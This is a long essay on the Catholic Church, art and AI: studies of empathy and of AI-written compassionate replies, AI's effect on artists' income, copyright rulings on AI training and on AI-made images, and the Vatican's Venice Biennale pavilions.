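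None of this research involved contemporary art at a university, and the triennial's organisers have announced no plans to measure its effect on visitors. They could copy the Arkansas lottery fairly cheaply. A university that shows an exhibition for two months could choose at random which classes visit in the first month, then compare them with the other classes before those visit. Counting how many students in each group signed up to volunteer would be a better test than a questionnaire.

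### Is empathy a good guide?

Even if art makes people more empathetic, they may not behave better as a result. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling what other people feel is a poor basis for moral decisions. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually somebody attractive, nearby or similar to us, and neglects everyone else. It is also insensitive to the number of people suffering, so one child in a well may move us more than a famine.

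Bloom relies partly on a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which empathy made people less fair. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had a greater need or had waited longer. Of those asked to stay objective, 33% moved her, compared with 73% of those asked to imagine how she felt.

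An exhibition has the same limitation, because its curators choose whom to feature. Visitors in Boston who watched strangers eat the last meals of executed prisoners learned nothing from it about the people those prisoners had killed. Another curator could have featured the victims instead and moved visitors just as much.

Bloom's alternative is "rational compassion", which means caring about people and then using reason to decide how to help. He objects to sharing other people's feelings. He accepts that understanding them is useful, though he points out that bullies find it useful too. His objection therefore applies less obviously to Stein's empathy than to Lipps's. On her account, I don't need to feel my friend's grief as my own to grasp that it is his. But her account doesn't avoid the spotlight problem, since I can grasp only the grief of people I meet or hear about.

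Another reply is that empathy for one person can extend to others. In 1997, Batson and colleagues had people listen to an interview with a convicted murderer. Those who had imagined his feelings had a better opinion of murderers in general when an interviewer phoned them a week or two later about what seemed an unrelated matter. The researchers found similar effects for people with AIDS and homeless people. Jamil Zaki, in *The War for Kindness* (2019), argues that people can choose whom to empathise with and can get better at including strangers. If so, the bias that Bloom describes is a reason to choose subjects widely, and seven groups of curators on three or four continents are more likely to do that than a single group.

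That reply seems right, but it does not help with waiting lists. To decide fairly who gets treated first, people need rules that apply to patients they have never met. Leo seems to agree. In paragraph 123, he praises the desire for good when it takes shape in "laws, institutions and practices", such as the Refugee Convention. The encyclical is closer to Bloom on this point than the cardinal's essay is.

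### AI replies that people find compassionate

The triennial's other claim is that machines can only simulate empathy. They can simulate it well. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on an online forum. Health professionals who did not know which answers were ChatGPT's rated 45% of them as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers and wrote 52 words on average, whereas the chatbot wrote 211, so part of the difference may be that the chatbot's longer answers had more room for politeness.

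In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht had GPT-4 and people, some of them trained crisis-line workers, reply to short personal accounts of good and bad experiences. Across four experiments with 556 participants, readers rated the AI's replies about 16% more compassionate and preferred them about two-thirds of the time. They still favoured the AI's replies when the researchers told them who had written each one.

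Readers felt that the AI's replies conveyed more understanding and care. A language model can do this every time because it doesn't have the fatigue that can leave a person less sympathetic by the end of a shift. But the readers were judging replies to somebody else's story. The replies were also single typed messages, which leave out most of what a crisis worker does, such as listening to a caller's voice, staying on the line in silence or sending an ambulance.

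### What changes when people know

People value sympathy more when they believe it comes from a person. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants typically described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading it. Those who suspected that the person had used AI to help valued the reply less.

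This doesn't contradict Ovsyannikova's result, because the two groups measured different things. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and the AI's did better despite any penalty for the label. Rubin and colleagues changed only the label, as in the experiments on labelled stories and paintings. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found both effects in one project. AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from other participants did, but people felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written the message.

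In Rubin's results, the label mainly hurt replies that expressed shared feeling or care. It had much less effect on those that only showed an understanding of what the person had been through. This makes sense because "You sound torn between relief and guilt" can be accurate whoever writes it, and the reader can check it against her own feelings. "My heart aches for you" is true only if the writer has feelings.

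People in Rubin's experiments who wanted emotional support generally preferred a human to an AI, even when they would have to wait much longer for the reply. Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht report the same pattern in *People Choose to Receive Human Empathy Despite Rating AI Empathy Higher*. Similarly, most people would probably rather have a handwritten card from a clumsy friend than a better card from a company, because the friend took the trouble.

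### Would Stein call it empathy?

Stein describes empathy as one subject's experience of another's experience. If an AI system has no experiences, nothing it writes can be empathy, however accurate, though it may still work out that a user is grieving. Stein discusses a similar kind of inference when she considers the theory that we understand others by analogy, seeing a frown like our own and inferring the feeling that usually goes with it. She accepts that people sometimes reason this way, but thinks it gives them only a probable belief about another person's pain, not direct awareness of it. A chatbot's "understanding" would be at best a belief of this kind, but with no subject who holds it.

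When a user reads an AI's "I'm so sorry" and senses concern behind it, she is doing what Stein describes, grasping a feeling as belonging to somebody else. But if nobody has the feeling, she is mistaken, much as she would be if she took an actor for a real mourner. Stein allowed that empathy can deceive us. In paragraph 100, Leo says that simulated words build the "appearance" of a relationship, which describes this mistake fairly well.

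The experiments can't show that Leo is right about this, because they measure what people perceive, not whether a language model feels concern. High ratings for compassion show that a reply looks compassionate, which he already accepts. The drop in ratings when people see an AI label shows only that many people share his view.

Stein's support for Leo also has limits. She gave the body an important part in empathy. She wrote that we see a hand resting on a table as pressing and feeling, unlike the book beside it, and a chatbot has no body we could see this way. But she did not think that understanding others required a body. She wrote in her dissertation that God could comprehend a person's life only through empathy, and that a believer grasps God's love or anger in the same way. In a later work, she imagined a being with purely intellectual motives and no bodily life. According to the Stanford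 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might still grasp values but would lack the drive to act on them. She was describing a spirit, not software, but someone who argues from Stein that AI cannot empathise still has to show that it has no experience, not just that it has no body.

### Can an appearance still help?

Leo concedes that simulated care is sometimes helpful. This fits the finding by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that talking with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. Someone awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and feels better whether or not the chatbot's concern is real.

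If he is also right that users may gradually stop wanting human company, clear labels would not be enough, because a user could know she was talking to software and still lose interest in her friends.

Almost none of the experiments on AI empathy lasted long enough to test this. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI came closer in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much people use a chatbot, run the experiment for months and record how often participants see their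 friends.

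## What is AI doing to artists' income and rights?

Some illustrators, designers and translators have lost work to AI, but US official statistics up to 2024 show no clear fall in artists' earnings. The largest losses reported in headlines are forecasts. Courts have not decided whether companies may train AI on artists' work without permission, and the biggest settlement so far went to authors and publishers of books. In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a picture that an AI system made by itself.

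Leo XIV touched on both money and rights in October but did not propose any measure on pay or copyright. He said that machine images rest on "millions of images created by others". "Millions" is an understatement, since LAION-5B, the collection from which the developers of Stable Diffusion drew their training pictures, lists about 5.85 billion captioned images. Quoting his own speech from a week earlier at UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, Leo XIV also said that promoting culture is impossible without "improving the lives" of the people who work in it.

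### What artists have lost so far

Some of the best evidence comes from online platforms, where researchers can compare behavior before and after an AI release. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied posts on Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art. They followed the established artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool, who were the majority. After a prominent image generator came out, illustrators posted significantly fewer works and viewers bookmarked illustrations less. Comic artists were less affected, which the researchers attribute to comics' need for a consistent style from panel to panel.

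Illustrators cut back on posting most if they drew characters from franchises for which AI users had uploaded large numbers of pictures. This is the study's most convincing finding, because a general loss of interest in posting would not explain why the drop was larger for those franchises. But uploads and bookmarks don't measure income, and many people on Pixiv draw for fun.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, 2025) examined job advertisements on a large freelancing platform. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% compared with those for jobs that AI could not easily do. The data end in 2023, when the generators were much worse than they are now.

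A survey by the Freelance League of Japan found that about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals had lost income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Most of them lost between 10% and 50% of their income, but 2.7% of all respondents lost more than half. In spring 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 visual creators, and 22% reported a loss. The most common reason was fewer orders from companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

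The two surveys covered different groups, so these figures don't show that losses nearly doubled between them. People who are angry about AI may also be more likely to respond, and illustrators often have to guess why a client stopped hiring them. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports declining income growth among 1,500 illustrators worldwide, but it doesn't separate AI from other causes such as inflation or falling magazine budgets.

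The Japanese respondents who lost money said their clients wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, and often required AI tools. Lower fees could cancel the gain for artists who hope to protect themselves by using AI. In Zhou and Lee's study of an art-sharing website, artists who adopted AI produced 25% more work. An illustrator who did the same would earn no more than before if her fee per piece fell by 20%.

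Translators have faced competition from machines for longer. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local US labour markets and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that about 28,000 more translation jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT. In an early 2024 survey of about 800 members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI.

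The evidence on musicians is thinner. Deezer, a French streaming service, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new music delivered to it. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so even if Deezer had paid for every play, AI tracks could have earned only about 0.5% of its pool. The danger is probably greater for musicians who write background music for advertisements and videos, because their clients may not care who composed it.

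### What official statistics show

The polling company Gallup published an analysis of US government employment and wage figures from 2017 to 2024, comparing artistic occupations whose tasks generative AI can do more easily with those it affects less. Earnings followed similar paths in both groups. AI's estimated effect on earnings was slightly positive, but too small to distinguish from zero. In 2023, employment grew slightly more slowly in some of the occupations more exposed to AI.

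This doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys. The US government's main wage survey leaves out the self-employed, and freelancers are the easiest workers for clients to drop. Averages can also hide losses. If 12% of artists lost 30% of their income while everyone else gained 4%, average income would hardly change. The figures also stop in 2024, so they don't cover the last two years, when image and music generators improved.

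In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, the economist Christos Makridis says he thinks creative work is being reorganised. He says artists may go through more versions, produce more and work longer hours before their pay adjusts. He adds that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important. The label experiments give this some support, although most participants were not spending their own money.

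### The forecasts

In February 2026, UNESCO warned that by 2028 generative AI would cut income by up to 24% for music creators and 21% for people who make films and television. Its report covers more than 120 countries and is summarised in UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026).

The same two percentages appeared in a December 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for composers, film-makers and other creators. The two warnings should therefore not count as independent evidence. The study estimated how large the market for AI-generated music and video would become and how much of it would replace human work. Its forecast may still be right, but CISAC campaigns for AI companies to pay its members, so an estimate from another source would be useful.

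The forecast loss of 24% by 2028 is far larger than the 0.5% of streams that Deezer reported in late 2025. The forecast covers more than streaming, and AI music could spread quickly once listeners accept it, but nobody has yet measured a loss of that size across a whole artistic profession.

### Training on artists' work: the United States

American courts have mostly asked whether AI training is fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

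The first two major rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, and both concerned books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The payment was for how Anthropic obtained the books, since Alsup had already ruled that it could train on books it acquired lawfully.

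Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's copying harmed their market. But he suggested that others might win by showing "market dilution," in which large numbers of AI books could reduce demand for human ones even if no AI book copied any of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases.

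On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had built an AI search engine for lawyers. Ross trained it on memos that contractors wrote with the help of headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law, from the legal database Westlaw. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting text that mostly restates the law.

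Artists can take some encouragement from the Ross ruling, because an image generator also competes with the people whose pictures it was trained on. But the judges noted that Ross's system was not generative. It found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, so an image company could argue that its own use is quite different.

The main case by visual artists is moving slowly. Cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and the case now includes Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge has postponed the hearing to 29 September 2027, about five years after image generators came on the market. At that hearing, he could decide the case or let it proceed on behalf of a whole class of artists. He has not set a trial date.

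Large companies have more leverage. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which responded by demanding that the studios reveal their own use of AI (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. Those deals included plans for licensed services. Each musician's share of the money depends on their contract with the label.

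US courts had not settled the overall question about AI training by 5 November 2026, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Rights holders filed eight more AI copyright lawsuits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### Britain and the European Union

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped the claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some generated pictures had reproduced its watermark. In November 2026, Getty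 asked the Court of Appeal to reverse the copyright decision, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Whatever that court decides, a company may still be able to avoid British rules on training by training its models abroad.

Under an exception in EU law for text and data mining, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Artists who did not know about the rule when the EU adopted it in 2019 may have permitted this copying by not reserving their rights.

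German courts have applied the exception in different ways. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the collecting society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that the exception did not cover this. The following month, an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, who had objected to LAION copying one of his pictures while compiling its collection.

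In the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company is suing Google. The court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. However, a chatbot that fetches press articles live to answer a question may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

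Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the court, finds in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training AI involves copying, but his reasoning on the exception seems to favour developers. He sees no conflict with the normal ways of exploiting a work and no unreasonable harm to its owner. The court often follows such advice but does not have to.

### The case for training without permission

On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice sided with AI developers, telling the New York court handling the lawsuits against OpenAI that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) explains the department's reasoning and agrees with most of it. Matthew Sag is a law professor who has defended a similar principle since 2009.

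The department argued that a developer copies text so a model can learn statistical patterns such as vocabulary and syntax, whereas people read the text for pleasure or instruction. Search engines and plagiarism detectors also have to copy whole works, and courts have allowed this because they don't normally pass the works' expression on to the public. If a model reproduces somebody's work, the owner can sue over that output.

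The government also rejected the idea of market dilution. It argued that copyright protects a writer's expression but does not give anyone a right to be free of competition. Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department said requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage. Sag thinks the department should have said more about scale. Societies such as ASCAP can license millions of songs, but he doubts that anyone could do the same for billions of works. He says the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of what leading models need.

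The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replied in an October brief to the same court that markets for licensing training data already exist and that training does not serve a truly different purpose. It also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer. The US Copyright Office had reported in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not.

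The point about expression seems sound for most individual pictures, because a generator that learned from billions of images rarely reproduces any one of them. It is weaker when a user asks for work "in the style of" a living illustrator and gets a usable substitute. Copyright doesn't normally protect a style, so the illustrator could lose commissions with no legal claim over the results.

Winning a legal case over training might not help her much either. If an image company paid $1.5 billion, the same amount as Anthropic, for the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B, each picture would earn about 26 cents. An illustrator with a thousand pictures in the collection would get a single payment of roughly $256. A company can also train on licensed pictures, as Adobe says it did for Firefly, and its image generator would still compete with her. Consent and payment matter for fairness, but they would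 not bring back the orders that the Japanese illustrators lost.

### Who owns an AI picture?

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine. It produced a picture of railway tracks running through a flowery archway, and he applied for copyright, listing the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ruling that a work must have a human author in the first instance to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026).

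The appeals judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and can pass to a widow or children, and authors own property and sign documents. The judges reasoned that none of this makes sense for a machine, so Congress must have meant authors to be people. They did not have to decide what a machine can feel or what art is. They also left open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had said that the machine made the picture on its own.

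In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, however long, don't give a user copyright in what current AI systems generate, because the user doesn't control how the system carries them out. Repeating a prompt and picking the best result doesn't change this. But a person can have copyright in her own drawing if it remains visible in the output, in changes she makes to a generated picture, or in a creative arrangement of generated material, though only in what she contributed. The day after the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker had built up by selecting and regenerating areas of a generated picture dozens of times.

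This line differs from the Pope's. Paul, who typed a one-line prompt for a condolence card, would own no copyright in his picture, and neither would anyone else. Marta's case is less certain. Her mother's death and her months of work would matter to Leo, but the Office does not consider grief and gives little weight to choosing among outputs. Her claim would depend on whether her own drawings are recognisable in the picture and how she removed the figure from the chair. She could probably claim that edit if she made it herself, but probably not if she typed "empty chair" and the AI made it.

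Copyright law also protects human work that means nothing to its maker, a far lower standard than Leo's. An absent-minded holiday snapshot qualifies, because American courts require only minimal creativity. British law went further in 1988 and protected computer-generated works with no human author, giving the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements. The human-author rule may still help artists a little, because a publisher that wants to stop rivals from copying its new cartoon character has a reason to pay somebody to draw it.

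### What the encyclical offers

In paragraph 108 of the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that data is "the product of many contributors" and should not be sold off or entrusted to a few. He says its ownership cannot be left only in private hands and calls for creative thinking about managing it as "a common or shared good". He does not mention pictures or copyright here, but a collection of AI training data fits his description well, since its value comes from millions of people who each added very little.

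Artists may not like the idea of data as a shared good, because copyright is private ownership and someone who holds that idea could conclude that everyone should be free to train on the data. In paragraph 109, Leo also calls for universal access to AI technologies. Yet in his January message he had asked for protection of creators' authorship and ownership. Leo has not proposed it, but a levy on AI companies, paid into a fund that supports artists in general, might satisfy both aims. It would avoid Sag's problem of scale because nobody would have to trace each picture.

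Paragraph 109 also says that solidarity requires us to recognise the "hidden, often exploited workers" who sustain AI systems. The phrase probably refers to the people who label data and filter out violent images for low pay. Illustrators are not hidden in the same way, but AI systems also depend on their work, usually without their knowledge.

Leo discusses the dignity of work from paragraph 148 of the encyclical, along with unemployment and "an economy that values dignity". He wrote the encyclical for the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), which argued that a wage too low to live on is unjust even if the worker agreed to it. The same reasoning would apply to an illustrator who accepts half her old fee because the client could use a generator instead. John Paul II added in 1981 that the value of work comes primarily from the person doing it. If so, a levy would be only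 a partial answer, because it would replace some of an artist's income without giving her work.

The triennial has little to do with AI's effect on artists' income and rights. Its new commissions should mean paid work for the artists chosen, but it is unclear how much they receive. The organisers have not announced any measures on copyright or AI training.

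## What does the Church want from artists, and how does it use AI itself?

Since the 1960s, popes have asked artists to make the Christian message visible, to create beauty, to remember the poor and, most recently, to help protect what is human. The Vatican itself uses AI, for example to survey St Peter's Basilica and translate services there. Its 2026 pavilion in Venice included two artists known for their work with AI. Nearly all of this fits Pope Leo's view of AI as a tool. It would be hard to reconcile with his October speech only if he meant that nothing made with AI can be art.

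### What the popes have asked for

When Leo XIV told artists in October that the Church needs them, he echoed Paul VI, who said "We need you" at a Mass for artists in the Sistine Chapel on 7 May 1964. Paul VI explained that his ministry was to make an invisible world understandable, and that artists were masters of this. Leo quoted that passage but left out the apology Paul VI made with it.

Paul VI admitted that the Church had treated artists badly. It had told them to imitate, and to keep to its own styles, traditions and masters. He compared this to putting a cloak of lead on them, and asked their forgiveness. He also said that the Church had stopped explaining its beliefs to artists and had turned to cheap substitutes, such as mass-produced colour prints. Giuliano points out that the Church had expected artists to represent mysteries it had failed to communicate to them. Paul VI also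 complained that some modern artists spoke a language of Babel that even they did not always understand.

Leo's claim in his speech that the Church "has never considered art to be merely decorative" is hard to accept, because Paul VI apologised for a Church that had often settled for decoration. AI-generated images are an obvious modern equivalent of the cheap prints. A parish can now generate a picture of a saint in seconds, and neither the encyclical nor the October speech contains an instruction against this.

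John Paul II, who had been an actor and playwright, published his *Letter to Artists* at Easter 1999. He wrote that the Church needs art to communicate its message. He then asked whether art needs the Church, and answered that religion has always given artists some of their richest subjects. He also saw value in art with no religious content, and thought that even artists who explore the worst of evil give voice to a desire for redemption.

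John Paul II also wrote that artists express themselves so fully in a work that it reveals who they are, which is close to Antonio Spadaro's claim that a work contains somebody's biography. But John Paul II distinguished God, who creates from nothing, from human makers, who give form and meaning to what already exists. If people also only rework existing material, Leo can't dismiss machine images just because they come from other images. He has to say what a person adds, and John Paul II's answer would be the person's own self.

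Benedict XVI invited about 250 artists to the Sistine Chapel in November 2009, including the architect Zaha Hadid and the sculptor Anish Kapoor. He asked them to be custodians of beauty and to bring people hope. He said real beauty gives us a healthy shock that draws us out of ourselves, while false beauty is seductive and leaves us shut in. His description of false beauty seems to closely fit the polished sunsets that image generators produce when developers train them on popular taste, though he was not speaking about computers.

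Pope Francis made a more political request of artists in June 2023. He told about 200 of them in the same chapel that they were a little like prophets, because they show people things it would be more comfortable to hide, and he asked them not to forget the poor. He greeted one guest, the American photographer Andres Serrano, with a smile and a thumbs-up, although Serrano's 1987 picture of a crucifix submerged in urine had outraged many Christians.

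The Church's requests to artists have become less specifically religious over time. Paul VI wanted help with preaching, while Leo wants an alliance "for safeguarding what is human", which an atheist could join. Leo's request is also vaguer than a commission to paint the Resurrection. An artist has to guess what safeguarding the human involves, or else accept the Church's account of what a human being is.

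### The prison and the garden

The Holy See first had a pavilion at the Venice art Biennale in 2013, with works on the opening chapters of Genesis. It took part again in 2015 and then missed three editions. Cardinal Tolentino has since made Venice a regular commitment, and Cristiano Grisogoni, of his department, told Harris that the Vatican now has "a stable presence" there. The Vatican also has a contemporary art space near St Peter's, Conciliazione 5, where the British painter George Rouy showed a new painting with a sound work in 2026.

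The Vatican held its 2024 pavilion, "With My Eyes", in an active women's prison on the island of Giudecca. Visitors handed in their phones at the gate, and prisoners led the tours. The painter Claire Tabouret made portraits from the women's family photographs, and Simone Fattal copied their poems and letters onto slabs of lava. On the front of the prison chapel, Maurizio Cattelan painted an enormous pair of dirty feet and called the picture *Father*. He was a surprising choice, since one of his best-known sculptures shows John Paul II knocked to the ground by a meteorite.

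On 28 April 2024, Francis became the first pope to visit the Biennale. He told the artists that art should be a "city of refuge" where everybody belongs. Leo praised the same pavilion in October. He said the prisoners had been able to teach visitors something about art, and that the aim had not been to bring art into a prison.

Some Catholics hated the installation. Studio Matters' *Francis, the Venice Biennale, and the Vacuum of Belief* called it "devoid of anything that might be called a Christian aesthetic" and took it as a sign that the Vatican was becoming secular from within. That is overstated, since bare, dirty feet have a long history in Christian painting and Francis often washed prisoners' feet on the Thursday before Easter. But the critic was right that a visitor who knew nothing about Christianity would have learned little about it there.

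The 2025 pavilion, at the architecture Biennale, was a building site. The architects began repairing Santa Maria Ausiliatrice and treated the repairs as the exhibition. The complex, in the east of the city, started as a hospice for pilgrims. According to Arquitectura Viva, Tolentino wanted a project based on *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

The 2026 pavilion, "The Ear Is the Eye of the Soul", ran from 9 May to 22 November in the same complex and in a monastery garden beside the railway station. Its subject was Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess who composed music, wrote about medicine and described her visions. The Dicastery for Culture and Education's *IL PADIGLIONE DELLA SANTA SEDE “L’orecchio è l’occhio dell’anima”* (2026) lists 24 participants, counting each pair or group as one. They include Brian Eno, Patti Smith, FKA Twigs, Meredith Monk, Terry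 Riley, the film-maker Jim Jarmusch, the Chilean poet Raúl Zurita and the nuns of the German abbey that continues the one Hildegard founded. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo was the main sponsor.

Kleyboldt's *Vatikan überrascht bei der Biennale in Venedig* describes how visitors to the garden put on headphones and walked for about 40 minutes through vines, herbs and fruit trees. Near the herb bed they heard Ermanno Barucco, the friar in charge of the garden, whispering "thyme, balm, rosemary". The artists had told him to speak more slowly and quietly, as if praying. By a small chapel they heard Smith reciting a long poem in the voice of the Virgin Mary. A young Canadian told Kleyboldt it was the best thing she had seen at the Biennale.

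The other building had a library of books by and about Hildegard, recordings of the nuns' daily prayers, and the last work of the German film-maker Alexander Kluge, who died in March 2026. Kluge also supplied the pavilion's title. His installation of films and pictures had twelve stations in three rooms, with images from Hildegard's manuscripts beside modern texts and paintings.

The pavilion's artists had to respond to Hildegard, but they could use chant, electronics, spoken words or silence.

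### The AI artists in the Vatican's pavilion

At least two of the participants, the married couple Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, are known for their work with AI. For *The Call*, at the Serpentine gallery in London, they recorded community choirs around Britain and used the recordings to train models that sing. The singers agreed to this, and the artists tried out a way for the singers to share control of the data. Herndon and Dryhurst also helped found Spawning, a company that lets artists check whether their pictures are in LAION-5B and ask developers not to train on them. They therefore share several of Leo's worries about how AI uses other people's work, but they have drawn a different conclusion about the technology.

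Kluge had experimented with AI images late in life. The Academy of Fine Arts Vienna has published a photograph of his 2026 exhibition there with a caption identifying "AI Art" on one of the screens. It is unclear from the published descriptions of the Venice pavilion whether he, or Herndon and Dryhurst, used AI for the works shown there.

The two curators, Hans Ulrich Obrist and Ben Vickers, had no objection. Obrist runs the Serpentine's artistic programme, and Vickers founded its department for art and technology. Obrist told Plaza Lazo, in *MUSIC BECOMES A BRIDGE BETWEEN BODY AND WORLD*, that Herndon and Dryhurst already had a deep connection to Hildegard, and that he wanted the pavilion to become a lasting system of collaboration, including "between humans and machines". At the same time, he was organising another exhibition in Venice with the couple, about art made from rules, some of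 which were AI models. Vickers called the Rule of St Benedict, which has governed monasteries since the sixth century, "the original protocol". He meant that a good set of rules can lead to results nobody planned.

Soundwalk Collective, which arranged the pavilion's recordings, also built an instrument there that picks up the electrical activity of plants and the faint sounds of wind, water, wood and insects. It turns these into constantly changing music without anyone choosing each note. The Dicastery does not describe the instrument as AI, and it doesn't match Leo's definition of machine output, because it draws on a garden rather than on other people's works. But anyone who thinks that a maker must have lived through what a work expresses would have to look for that experience in the people who built the instrument, which is how Hertzmann would treat an image generator.

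Straight after describing this instrument, the Dicastery for Culture and Education quoted Leo's remark that algorithms repeat what works while art opens up what is possible. The department evidently saw no contradiction between criticising algorithms and exhibiting an electronic device that composes. Leo did not seem to see one either. In the speech in which he separated art from machine output, he also thanked the pavilion's artists and curators, including two artists who work with AI. He probably had in mind pictures that a machine produces with little human involvement, not the work of every artist who uses AI, or he had not thought about artists like Herndon at all.

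### Who decides what is human?

Giuliano notes in her essay that Paul VI, in the homily in which he apologised, was uneasy about art that seemed to threaten the integrity of the human being, "of which the Church considered itself the guardian". In her account, he invited artists to find a new language for the faith, but not necessarily to question the idea of humanity that the Church wanted them to represent. Leo's "alliance for safeguarding what is human" could limit artists in the same way.

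She connects this with an old ambiguity in how the Church understands itself. Jesus told Peter that he would build his Church on this rock, and Catholics have understood the rock in two ways. It can mean faith, a relationship with something nobody can own or guarantee, or it can mean an institution that has outlasted empires, partly through what it owns. The first reading suggests that the Church searches with artists for what it means to be human, without knowing in advance what they will find. The second suggests that it already has the answer and wants artists to protect it.

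Church documents at least partly support the second reading. In April 2024, the Vatican's doctrinal office published *Dignitas Infinita*, which lists what the office considers grave violations of human dignity. The list includes poverty, war, the abuse of migrants and violence against women, as well as abortion, surrogacy, gender theory and sex changes. Many artists would defend "the human" against poverty or AI but would regard the Church's teaching on gender as an attack on some people. A transgender artist who joined Leo's alliance would be helping to protect a definition of the human that she thinks misdescribes her.

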